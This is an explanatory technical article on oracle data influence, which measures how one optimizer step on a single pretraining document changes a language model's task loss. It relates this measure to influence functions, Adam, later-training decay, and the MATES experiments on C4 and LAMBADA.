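# Oracle data influence: how one pretraining document changes a language model's task loss

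## What it means for one document to change a task loss

Oracle data influence is the change in a language model's error on a chosen task after the model trains for one step on a single piece of text. Researchers measure it on a model that is partway through training. The web holds far more text than developers can train on, so they want to choose the text that improves the model most. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) named the measurement in *MATES* and used it to pick training data while a model was still learning.

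Yu and colleagues studied a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) that had completed 10,000 of its 50,000 training steps. They scored 80,000 randomly sampled texts, including a blog story about a woman who visits a sick man called Jonathan. The task was LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. To score the story, one copies the model, trains the copy on the story for one step, and measures the error on LAMBADA before and after. Suppose the error fell from 3.1000 to 3.0994. (These values are made up, because the paper prints ranks, not errors.) The story's score would then be the difference, 0.0006. A single step is expected to have a tiny effect, so the score means little until it is compared with those of other texts. The blog story ranked first of all 80,000. By step 20,000 it had dropped to rank 6,376, which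 is still in the top 8 per cent.

### The probe score

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The *loss* measures how badly it predicts. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of one in twenty gives a loss of about 3, and certainty gives 0. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An *optimizer step* uses the gradient to move all the parameters a short way in a direction that should lower the loss. In its simplest form the step is

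$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $z$ for the training text, $\ell$ for its loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Yu and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one point of the run.

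A probe also needs a task. The *reference set* $R$ is a collection of held-out examples of that task, 1,024 of them in *MATES*, and the *reference loss* $L_R(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on them. Write $A(\theta_t, z)$ for the parameters after one optimizer step on document $z$. The *probe score* is then

$$s_t(z) = L_R(\theta_t) - L_R(A(\theta_t, z))$$

or the loss before minus the loss after. A positive score means that the document helped. Each probe has to start from the same parameters and the same running averages in the optimizer, otherwise the second document's score would include some of the first document's effect. The loss before the step is therefore the same for every document at a given checkpoint. It has no bearing on how the documents rank; it only fixes the zero point, which separates the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

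The literature uses two sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define influence as the change in loss when a training example gets more weight, so a harmful example has a positive influence. Yu and colleagues start from that definition, derive the loss after the step minus the loss before it, and then flip the sign so that positive means helpful. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, had already used this difference, the loss before minus the loss after. They summed it over every step at which training used the example and called the total "idealized influence". A probe score is one term of that sum, except that the document need not belong to the training data.

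Garima and colleagues also ran into the problem that real training steps average the gradients of many documents, with no obvious way to divide the resulting change in loss among them. The probe avoids this by taking a step on one document alone, so it is clear which document caused the change. However, the real run never takes such a step. In *MATES*, each ordinary step uses 512 texts at once.

The score is called an "oracle" because Yu and colleagues treat it as the correct answer for a small model to predict. Probing every document in a web-scale corpus would take too much compute, so they probe a sample, train the small model to predict the scores from the text, and check how well its ranking of documents agrees with the probed ranking. The score is an exact measurement of how training on one document alone, from one checkpoint, changes the loss on one task. It doesn't measure what a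 developer would most like to know, which is how much the document is worth by the end of training. A thousand steps later, other documents have built on what the model learned or overwritten it. The blog story's two ranks therefore need not contradict each other, since they describe the same text at two different points of the run.

### Four questions about the same document

"How much does this document matter?" can mean at least four things. In the table, $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters at the end of training, and a positive value always means that the document or the new mixture lowered the reference loss.

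| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| Removal: what if training had left $z$ out? | $L_R(\hat\theta_{-z}) - L_R(\hat\theta)$ |
| Reweighting: what if $z$ had counted slightly more? | $-\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} L_R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon})$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Next step: what if the model trains on $z$ now? | $L_R(\theta_t) - L_R(A(\theta_t, z))$ |
| Mixture change: what if the corpus had proportions $w'$ instead of $w$? | $L_R(\theta_{w}) - L_R(\theta_{w'})$ |

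In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give formulas for removing data, reweighting it and changing the mixture, and warn that an estimate for one "does not license another". They treat the value of future data separately, as dependent on the checkpoint, the mixture and the remaining training budget. The probe score is the smallest case of future-data value, with one document and a budget of one step.

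Removal is the easiest of the four to understand but the hardest to measure. The resulting change in task loss is called the *leave-one-out effect*. The *MATES* run used 512 texts at each of 50,000 steps, or 25.6 million in all, and took four days on eight GPUs for the larger model. Repeating it once for every omitted text would take about 280,000 years on the same hardware. Even a single comparison is unreliable because a run's random seed can considerably change an example's influence, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out.

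Leave-one-out effects and probe scores can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose a corpus holds ten near-copies of a useful page. Deleting one of them probably changes nothing, as Garima and colleagues observe, although the ten together matter. A probe on any one copy can still give a clearly positive score at a checkpoint where the model has not yet learned the material. Conversely, a page that taught the model something at step 5,000 may score close to zero at step 40,000, when the model has nothing left to learn from it.

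Deleting one of $n$ documents amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight should predict the effect of deletion without retraining. The *influence function* is a formula for that slope. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. In neural networks the match is often poor, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the reasons in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The straight-line approximation was a minor one. Two others mattered more. A network that starts again from random parameters can settle on a different solution, and if the original run stopped before it converged, much of the difference after retraining comes from the extra training rather than the missing example. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions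 are fairly accurate estimates of something else, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were.

A single next step differs from reweighting in how the other documents affect the result. At the end of training, the parameters balance the losses on all the documents, so the others limit how far the parameters move when one document gets a little more weight. The influence function accounts for this limit through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A probe stops after one step, before further training on the other documents could limit the change.

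A single score captures a mixture change least well, because a mixture change swaps millions of documents at once. If two near-identical pages each score 0.0006, training on both will probably not lower the loss by 0.0012. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared documents chosen for their individual scores with documents chosen for their joint effect. The two selections diverged after about a hundred documents, fewer than a modern training batch contains. A developer who filters a corpus by probe score is making a mixture change. The definition of the score does not guarantee that the filtered corpus will train a better model, so this has to be tested by experiment.

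### Why the score uses loss, and what counts as a document

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, but accuracy is too coarse for a probe. For example, a model might give the correct last word of a LAMBADA passage a probability of 0.3000 and a wrong word 0.4000. If one training step raises the 0.3000 to 0.3003, the loss on that passage falls by 0.001, but the model's answer is still wrong. On a reference set of 1,024 examples, accuracy can only change in increments of about a tenth of a percentage point, and a single training step will often leave it unchanged. With accuracy as the target, many documents would therefore score exactly zero.

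Research on whole training runs gives further reasons to prefer loss to accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, particularly in small models. On hard tasks, a small model may do no better than guessing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) lists school mathematics, trivia and programming benchmarks where this happens, and replaces accuracy on them with the loss on the correct answer, which remains informative. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the improvement with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is roughly the spread of different models' results on a benchmark relative to the variation in one model's result during training. Replacing the usual metric with loss per byte of the correct answer raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from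 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

Loss is a proxy for the ability itself. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models of different sizes and training recipes all fell on one curve relating general text loss to benchmark results, which supports using loss as a guide. But those models differed by whole training runs. None of these three studies tested changes as small as a 0.0006 drop after one document, so there is much less support for the claim that such a drop predicts any more correct answers.

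In most of this literature, a "document" is one unit of training text, which is often not a whole web page. Pretraining software works most simply with rows of equal length, so developers commonly cut long pages up and join short ones together. A long article may therefore count as several documents. Yu and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens in *MATES*. Scoring a sequence tests exactly what training would use, but a cut can separate an argument from its conclusion, and the score then depends partly on where the cut falls. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026), which selects data with a related gradient-based score, rates individual documents instead to avoid the noise from truncation.

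### Where the idea comes from

The concern with single data points is older than language models. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to robust statistics, the study of methods that hold up when some of the data are bad. Statisticians in the 1970s wanted to know how far one outlier could pull a regression line, and for ordinary least squares there is no limit. The influence function dates from the same period, and Bae and colleagues credit it to Hampel in 1974 and Cook in 1979. Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017 as a way to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples responsible, without retraining. *MATES* applied the question to pretraining in 2024 and replaced the formula with an actual training step. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point, and a language model at step 10,000 is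 far from such a minimum.

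## From influence functions to a single training step

In *MATES*, Yu and colleagues derive the probe score from the influence function. The influence function requires the curvature of the whole training loss, and the probe score only two measurements of the reference loss. Most steps in the derivation are ordinary calculus, but one replaces a quantity with another that is easier to measure. How well a probe score indicates a document's long-run effect depends on how well that replacement works.

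### Reweighting one document

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss over $n$ documents, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimize it. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and train to the minimum again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\, J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z;\theta) \,\right]$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. This holds for every value of $\varepsilon$:

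$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the second term pushes the sum away from zero, and the parameters have to move to bring it back. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the speed of that movement:

$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

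Here $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $\hat\theta$. By the chain rule, the reference loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d L_R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\nabla L_R(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function. A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the reference loss, so from here on we drop the minus sign, and a positive value means that $z$ helps.

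The inverse Hessian scales how far one document moves the parameters, with less movement in directions where the other documents' losses rise more steeply. Compared with a direction of curvature 1, the same push moves the parameters a tenth as far when the curvature is 10 and ten times as far when it is 0.1.

The derivation requires that the gradient of the training loss be zero at the starting point and that the Hessian be invertible.

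### Replacing the retrained model with one step

Adding a document to the training data corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$. For a corpus of 25.6 million texts that is a weight of about 0.00000004, small enough for a straight-line approximation to be reasonable. The parameters then move by roughly $-\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Yu and colleagues put this shift back into the influence function (with its original sign) and obtain

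$$n\left[\, L_R(\hat\theta_{1/n}) - L_R(\hat\theta) \,\right]$$

which is $n$ times the reference loss with the extra document minus the reference loss without it. The Hessian no longer appears in the expression. It is still there implicitly, because finding $\hat\theta_{1/n}$ means training to the minimum again with all the other documents present.

Yu and colleagues then replace the optimum $\hat\theta$ with the current checkpoint $\theta_t$, and the retrained optimum $\hat\theta_{1/n}$ with $A(\theta_t, z)$, the checkpoint after one optimizer step on $z$. They write the result with a proportionality sign, but the derivation does not establish proportionality. With plain gradient descent, one step moves the parameters by $-\eta\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$, whereas retraining moves them by $-\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Even if both started from the same point, no single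 constant would convert one shift into the other for every document unless the curvature were the same in all directions. The derivation therefore motivates the probe but does not prove that it approximates the influence function.

### What damping repairs

Yu and colleagues support the move to an unconverged checkpoint with a remark about *damping*, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, so that the formula uses $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse or an unstable one, because some of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) are very small. A curvature of 0.0001 would multiply a document's push by 10,000. A negative curvature, possible at an unfinished checkpoint, would reverse the push. With $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier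 for a curvature of 0.0001 falls to about 1, and the one for a curvature of −0.1 changes from −10 to about 1.1.

Even with damping, the training gradient at an unconverged checkpoint is not zero. Further training would move the parameters whether or not $z$ had extra weight, so the first line of the derivation fails. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the original formula as undefined for such models.

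Bae and colleagues got around this by changing the objective. They replaced the training loss with a function that the checkpoint already minimizes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2 + \varepsilon\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on document $i$ has moved from its output at the checkpoint. The first two terms are never negative and both equal zero at $\theta_t$, so the checkpoint is a minimum when $\varepsilon = 0$, as the derivation requires. The derivation gives a parameter shift of $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$ per unit of weight, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same interpretation for language models. The damped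 formula therefore has an exact meaning even at a checkpoint where training is unfinished. It gives the response to $z$ under one penalty for changing the outputs on other documents and another for moving far from the checkpoint.

That still isn't what a probe measures. A plain gradient step on $z$ is the solution of a similar problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)^\top (\theta - \theta_t) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2$$

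A gradient step penalizes distance from the current parameters, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\lambda$, but it doesn't penalize changes to the outputs on other documents. It is the damped formula without $G$. Dropping $G$ makes little difference when $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $G$, but in that limit the influence function also reduces to a plain comparison of gradients. The remark in *MATES* explains why an influence can be defined at a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that one optimizer step measures it.

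Bae and colleagues offer a more favorable comparison. They liken the damped response to taking a limited number of steps from the old optimum, because stopping gradient descent early on a quadratic loss has much the same effect as damping. The probe's single step is the shortest such run. However, the steps in their comparison use the whole reweighted training loss, so the other documents counteract the change from the second step onwards, after the probe has ended.

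The damped formula is also an imperfect standard. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to rank the fine-tuning examples of four open-weight language models by their effect on how the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5 per cent of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained each model with those examples either deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and other weights did no better. This is stronger evidence against using the formula for large edits than against the formula itself, which concerns a tiny change to one example. But filtering a corpus is a large edit, so a score that departs from the influence function is not necessarily worse at predicting the effect of filtering.

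### The probe score to first order

For a small plain gradient step, a Taylor expansion of the reference loss around the checkpoint gives

$$s_t(z) \approx \eta\, \nabla L_R(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The *first-order estimate* is the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients of the document's loss and the task's loss. It is positive when a step that lowers the document's loss also lowers the task's loss. The estimate depends on the length of the document's gradient as well as its direction, so a document that the model predicts badly can get a large positive or negative score.

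The next term of the expansion is $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(z)^\top H_R\, \nabla \ell(z)$, where $H_R$ is the Hessian of the reference loss. It accounts for overshooting, when a step goes in a good direction but too far. A direct probe includes this term and all the higher-order ones, because it measures the loss after the step instead of estimating it. The probe therefore depends on the curvature of the reference loss, but not on the Hessian of the training loss, which the influence function inverts.

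A model with two parameters shows how much this can matter. Suppose the Hessian of the training loss is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the other documents hold the first parameter tightly and the second loosely. The reference gradient is $(1, 1)$, which means that both parameters matter equally to the task. Document A has gradient $(1, 0)$, document B has gradient $(0, 0.5)$, and the learning rate is 0.05.

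To first order, one step on A lowers the reference loss by $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and one step on B lowers it by $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, so the probe ranks A first. The inverse-Hessian products are $1/10 = 0.1$ for A and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for B, so the influence function ranks B first, by a factor of 50. Damping reduces this factor, and once $\lambda$ exceeds 9.8, the influence function also ranks A first.

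Overshooting can also reverse the order of A and B. If the reference loss has the same curvature as the training loss, a real probe would give A a score of 0.0375 instead of 0.05, while B's score would stay at almost exactly 0.025. At a learning rate above about 0.1, B would score higher than A even after a single step.

### Adam and stored momentum

Language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. Of Adam's running averages, $m$ covers past gradients and $v$ covers their squares. Leaving out weight decay and some corrections for the start of training, a step on document $z$ is

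$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)}{\sqrt{v} + \delta}$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how slowly the average changes and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division applies to each parameter separately. The average $v$ should also include the document's own squared gradient, but Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, leave that out so that every candidate document has the same denominator. The first-order score then has two parts:

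$$s_t(z) \approx c_t + \nabla L_R(\theta_t)^\top P_t\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The matrix $P_t$ is a *preconditioner*, which rescales the document's gradient before it is compared with the reference gradient. For Adam it is diagonal, with entries $\eta(1-\beta_1)/(\sqrt{v}+\delta)$. The number $c_t$ comes from the stored momentum $m$ and does not depend on the document.

The preconditioner gives larger steps to parameters whose recent gradients were small, which may restore part of the curvature correction that the plain step lost. Under a common approximation that builds the Hessian from products of gradients, parameters with high curvature also have large squared gradients. Suppose that $v$ is proportional to curvature in the two-parameter example. Adam then divides the first parameter's gradient by $\sqrt{10}$ and the second's by $\sqrt{0.1}$, and B scores five times as high as A, compared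 with half as high under plain gradient descent and 50 times as high with the inverse Hessian. The example favors Adam because its two parameters don't interact. In a real network the Hessian has large off-diagonal entries, which rescaling each parameter separately ignores.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues object to selection methods that compare raw gradients while the model trains with Adam or Muon, a newer optimizer that reshapes whole weight matrices, because these methods score documents for a step the optimizer would not take. A direct probe that runs the real optimizer avoids this mismatch. It also includes the document's own contribution to $v$, which limits how far one document can move the model. With the common settings of 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.95 for the corresponding constant in $v$, the document's gradient can move a parameter by at most about 0.45 times the learning rate, however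 large the gradient is.

Stored momentum affects the sign of a document's score more than its ranking. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the old average has nine times the weight of the new gradient, so much of the movement in a probe step may come from earlier batches. This contribution is the same for every document. *OPUS* drops it when ranking candidates, which to first order does not change the ranking.

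Stored momentum can shift the zero point of the scores. If momentum alone would raise the reference loss by 0.03, the plain-descent scores of A and B would fall from 0.05 and 0.025 to 0.02 and −0.005. B would then look harmful even though its own gradient lowers the loss. In *MATES*, the share of documents with positive scores was more than 20 per cent higher for LAMBADA than for other reference tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, is closer to what models learn in pretraining. If their probes carried stored momentum, part of the difference could arise because training was already lowering the LAMBADA loss at that point.

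A researcher who needs the sign can take one extra step with the document's gradient set to zero and subtract the change in loss from every score. Clearing Adam's averages before each probe would also remove the drift, but it would change the ranking. On the first step after clearing, Adam moves every parameter by about one learning rate in the direction that lowers the document's loss, whatever the size of the gradient, so A and B would tie at 0.05.

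### What later training does to the effect

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked how the final loss would change if $z$ were removed from the one batch that contained it, with the other batches and their order unchanged.

Removing $z$ from step $t$ displaces the parameters by $\eta_t \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$. At the next step, the model computes its gradient from a slightly different place. To first order the gradient differs by the Hessian times the displacement, so the step corrects part of it. After step $k$, what remains is the old displacement multiplied by $(I - \eta_k H_k)$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Repeating this until the end of training at step $T$ gives

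$$L_R(\theta'_T) - L_R(\theta_T) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L_R(\theta_T)^\top \left[\, \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters without $z$. A positive value means that the document helped. If training stops right after the step on $z$, the product is empty and the formula reduces to the first-order estimate, except that it uses the reference gradient after the step instead of before. Yu, Peng and colleagues split the general formula in the same spirit, into a plain inner product of gradients and a remainder that holds all the interactions with later data.

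In the two-parameter example, each later step multiplies A's effect by $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ and B's by $1 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.995$. With the gradients and the curvature held constant, the effects develop like this:

| Later steps | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0249 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0248 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.024 |

B's effect exceeds A's after two more steps. After ten, A's effect is almost gone, while B's has fallen by about 5 per cent. B's effect takes about 138 steps to halve.

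A's effect fades because training on other documents also changes the same parameter. Wang, Song and colleagues make this explicit by approximating the Hessian with products of gradients, which gives a formula that reduces a document's effect in proportion to how closely later gradients resemble its own. In their example, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow and keeps it if few do. But an effect grows along a direction of negative curvature, where the multiplier exceeds 1. If the learning rate times the curvature is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative, so a document that lowered the task loss after one step raises it after two.

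The formula also explains the large numbers that came from the inverse Hessian. Add up A's effect over every possible delay, $0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + \dots$, and the total is 0.1. The same sum for B is 5. These are exactly the inverse-Hessian products. In general,

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^k = H^{-1}$$

provided that the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough. The influence function therefore credits a document as if it were present at every step of an endless run. Wang, Song and colleagues derive a version of this result by averaging over all the steps at which the document could have entered, with the learning rate constant and every checkpoint and Hessian treated as equal to the last one.

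Pretraining usually shows the model each document once and runs for a finite number of steps. The value of a single exposure depends on how much training remains, so neither the probe score nor the inverse-Hessian product is the right measure of it. A is twice as valuable as B when no training remains, but B is nearly 500 times as valuable as A when ten steps remain.

The later-training formula also has weaknesses. Wang, Song and colleagues derived it for plain gradient descent but used it as an approximation for language models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They prove a limit on its error that does not grow with the length of the run, but in a long enough run this limit is larger than the effect of a single document. Their proof uses a learning rate that shrinks as the planned run gets longer, which makes the document's effect shrink too.

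In *BLISS*, Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025) criticize *MATES* because a single step misses the cumulative effects of training on selected data. They instead train a small substitute model on weighted documents and adjust the document weights to lower the model's validation loss. Computing that adjustment again involves the inverse Hessian, which they approximate with three steps of an iterative solver. Three steps may be too few to capture long-run effects. In the two-parameter example, a solver starting from zero with a step size of 0.05 would give A 0.0875 and B 0.075 after three steps, ranking them the same way as a single probe. B would overtake A only at the fourth step.

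### When the two rankings should agree

Later training preserves a ranking if it shrinks every document's useful effect by about the same factor. This happens when little training remains, or when the learning rate is so low that the remaining steps correct very little. It also happens when the documents act on directions of similar curvature, or when the optimizer's preconditioner evens out differences in curvature. If two scores are far apart, it takes a larger difference in how much their effects fade to reverse their order. The reference gradient also has to keep roughly the same direction. The probe uses the gradient at the checkpoint, but the long-run effect depends on the gradient at the end of training, when the model may already have learned what the document could teach it.

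The rankings should disagree most when a long training run follows and the candidate texts differ in how common their content is. A text can get the highest one-step score and still have no lasting effect if the rest of the corpus teaches the same thing. Rare but useful content can keep nearly all of its effect even when its score is modest. This suggests that one-step scores are biased towards material the model would soon have learned anyway, at least under plain gradient descent.

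*MATES* uses each round of scores to choose data for the next 10,000 steps. Under plain gradient descent, an effect keeps at least half its size over that many steps only if the learning rate times the curvature is below about 0.00007. In the two-parameter example, that product is 0.005 even for B.

Yu and colleagues also trained models on documents chosen directly by their probed scores, without using a small model to predict those scores. They did this only for a final stage of 200 steps, during which the learning rate falls to a sixteenth of its peak. Because of this decay, the 200 steps add up to about 68 steps at the peak rate. *MATES* therefore tested the probe most directly where a one-step ranking is most likely to be right.

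## Direct probes of single documents

The hard part of probing is making thousands of scores comparable, because documents differ only slightly in their effects. For one checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Save the parameters and the optimizer's state.
2. Compute the loss on the reference set.
3. Take one optimizer step on a single document.
4. Compute the loss again on the same reference examples.
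5. Subtract the new loss from the old one and record the difference.
6. Restore the saved parameters and optimizer state, and return to step 3 with the next document.

The optimizer's state includes Adam's running averages and its step counter, which Adam uses to correct the averages early in training. The learning rate has to stay the same for all documents, since a longer step changes the scores. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, adds the same change to every probe. Like stored momentum, to first order it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking.

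If the model were not fully restored after each probe, scores would drift as probing continued. Jing, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility*, checked for this while scoring fine-tuning examples for models that handle both images and text. They kept the parameters and optimizer state in memory and restored them after every probe. An example's position in the probing order explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variance in scores, and neighboring scores were almost uncorrelated.

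### Scores for web text

For *MATES*, Yu and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 25 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The models had 410 million and one billion parameters and used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models. The researchers probed 80,000 documents from a held-out part of the corpus at step 10,000, then another 20,000 every 10,000 steps. The later rounds could be smaller because the model that predicts the scores retains its training from earlier rounds.

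Yu and colleagues also probed the smaller model at step 50,000 with other reference tasks, including ARC-Easy and FLAN. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. They used a multiple-choice version, in which the model gives the letter of the correct option, and a plain-text version, in which it gives the answer in words. FLAN is a large collection of varied tasks phrased as instructions.

| Reference task | Share of positive scores | Standard deviation of scores |
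|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 46% | 0.114 |
| ARC-Easy, plain text | 28% | 0.085 |
| FLAN | 18% | 0.110 |
| ARC-Easy, multiple choice | 15% | 0.068 |

LAMBADA's lead of more than 20 points therefore holds over FLAN and multiple-choice ARC-Easy, but over plain-text ARC-Easy it was 18 points.

The two versions of ARC-Easy test the same knowledge, but nearly twice as many documents helped when the model had to answer in words rather than with a letter. Web text gives a model a lot of practice at continuing sentences and very little at replying with a letter. A document's score therefore depends partly on how closely its form resembles that of the reference examples.

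The negative scores are more likely a result of training on one document at a time than evidence that at least 72 per cent of C4 harms a model's answers to science questions. An ordinary training step in *MATES* averages the gradients of 512 documents, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. A step on one document has no such averaging, so it overshoots more easily. Where the reference loss curves upward, overshooting lowers every score, especially for the documents that move the model furthest. A document with a slightly negative score may well be useful as part of a batch.

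The scores are also far larger than the invented drop of 0.0006 in the blog story example. A typical document changed the LAMBADA loss by roughly a tenth, which is a lot for one page of text. The learning rate at that stage was 0.001, and scores are much smaller at lower learning rates.

### Separating one document from a batch

A document that helps on its own might matter less when it shares a step with others. To test this, Yu and colleagues probed again with batches of 16. Each batch gives only one change in loss, which they then had to divide among its 16 documents. They did so by regression:

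$$y_j \approx b + w_1 v_{j1} + w_2 v_{j2} + \dots + w_m v_{jm}$$

Here $y_j$ is the result for batch $j$, $v_{ji}$ is 1 if the batch contains document $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the contribution of document $i$. Suppose there are three documents, each batch contains two of them, and $b = 0$. Training on A and B lowers the loss by 0.03, on A and C by 0.05, and on B and C by 0.04. The only contributions that fit all three results are 0.02 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.03 for C.

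Yu and colleagues had 80,000 documents and measured 80,000 batches, so each document appeared in 16 batches on average. With as many unknown contributions as measurements, an ordinary regression could fit the measurement errors along with the real effects. They used LASSO regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_j \left( y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji} \right)^2 + \alpha \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero contribution, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A document's contribution stays nonzero only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty.

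The contributions estimated from batches of 16 documents and the scores from single documents had a Spearman correlation of 0.898. This means the *MATES* scores are not mostly noise, since unrelated errors would not produce such similar rankings. It also suggests that the artificial one-document step distorts the ranking little. However, a real *MATES* batch has 512 documents, far more than 16. The regression also assumes that contributions add up, so it cannot detect whether two documents in the same batch duplicate each other's effect.

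### LAMBADA as a stand-in for general ability

Developers of a general model care about more than predicting the last words of passages, so Yu and colleagues judged their models by average accuracy on nine tasks other than LAMBADA. A gain on these tasks could not come from selecting data for the test itself. To check how well LAMBADA represents the nine tasks, they compared its accuracy with the nine-task average across checkpoints of the smaller model and found a Spearman correlation of 0.877. The correlation was only 0.399 for ARC-Easy and 0.284 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, although both tasks are part of the average.

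These correlations are a good reason to prefer LAMBADA as a signal, but they don't show that a document that lowers LAMBADA loss will also raise accuracy on other tasks. A model improves at most tasks as it trains, so any measure that rises steadily will track the average across checkpoints. LAMBADA accuracy varied by about ten percentage points, enough to show a clear trend. ARC-Easy and PIQA accuracy varied by only about two points, with a standard error of about one point on each result, so sampling error could easily change the order of the checkpoints on those two tasks.

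### Training on the documents with the best scores

Yu and colleagues tested that more directly with the smaller model at step 40,000. They compared three ways of choosing documents for the final 200-step stage: the probe scores themselves, predicted scores, and DsDm, a method that estimates influence from the gradients of a separate, fully trained model. The table gives the average accuracy on the nine tasks with zero and two worked examples in the prompt.

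| Documents chosen by | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Predicted score | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| DsDm | 44.8% | 45.6% |

Yu and colleagues call the 0.8-point lead over DsDm significant for such a short training stage. The stage used 102,400 documents, about 0.5% of what the model had already been trained on, so a large difference would have been surprising.

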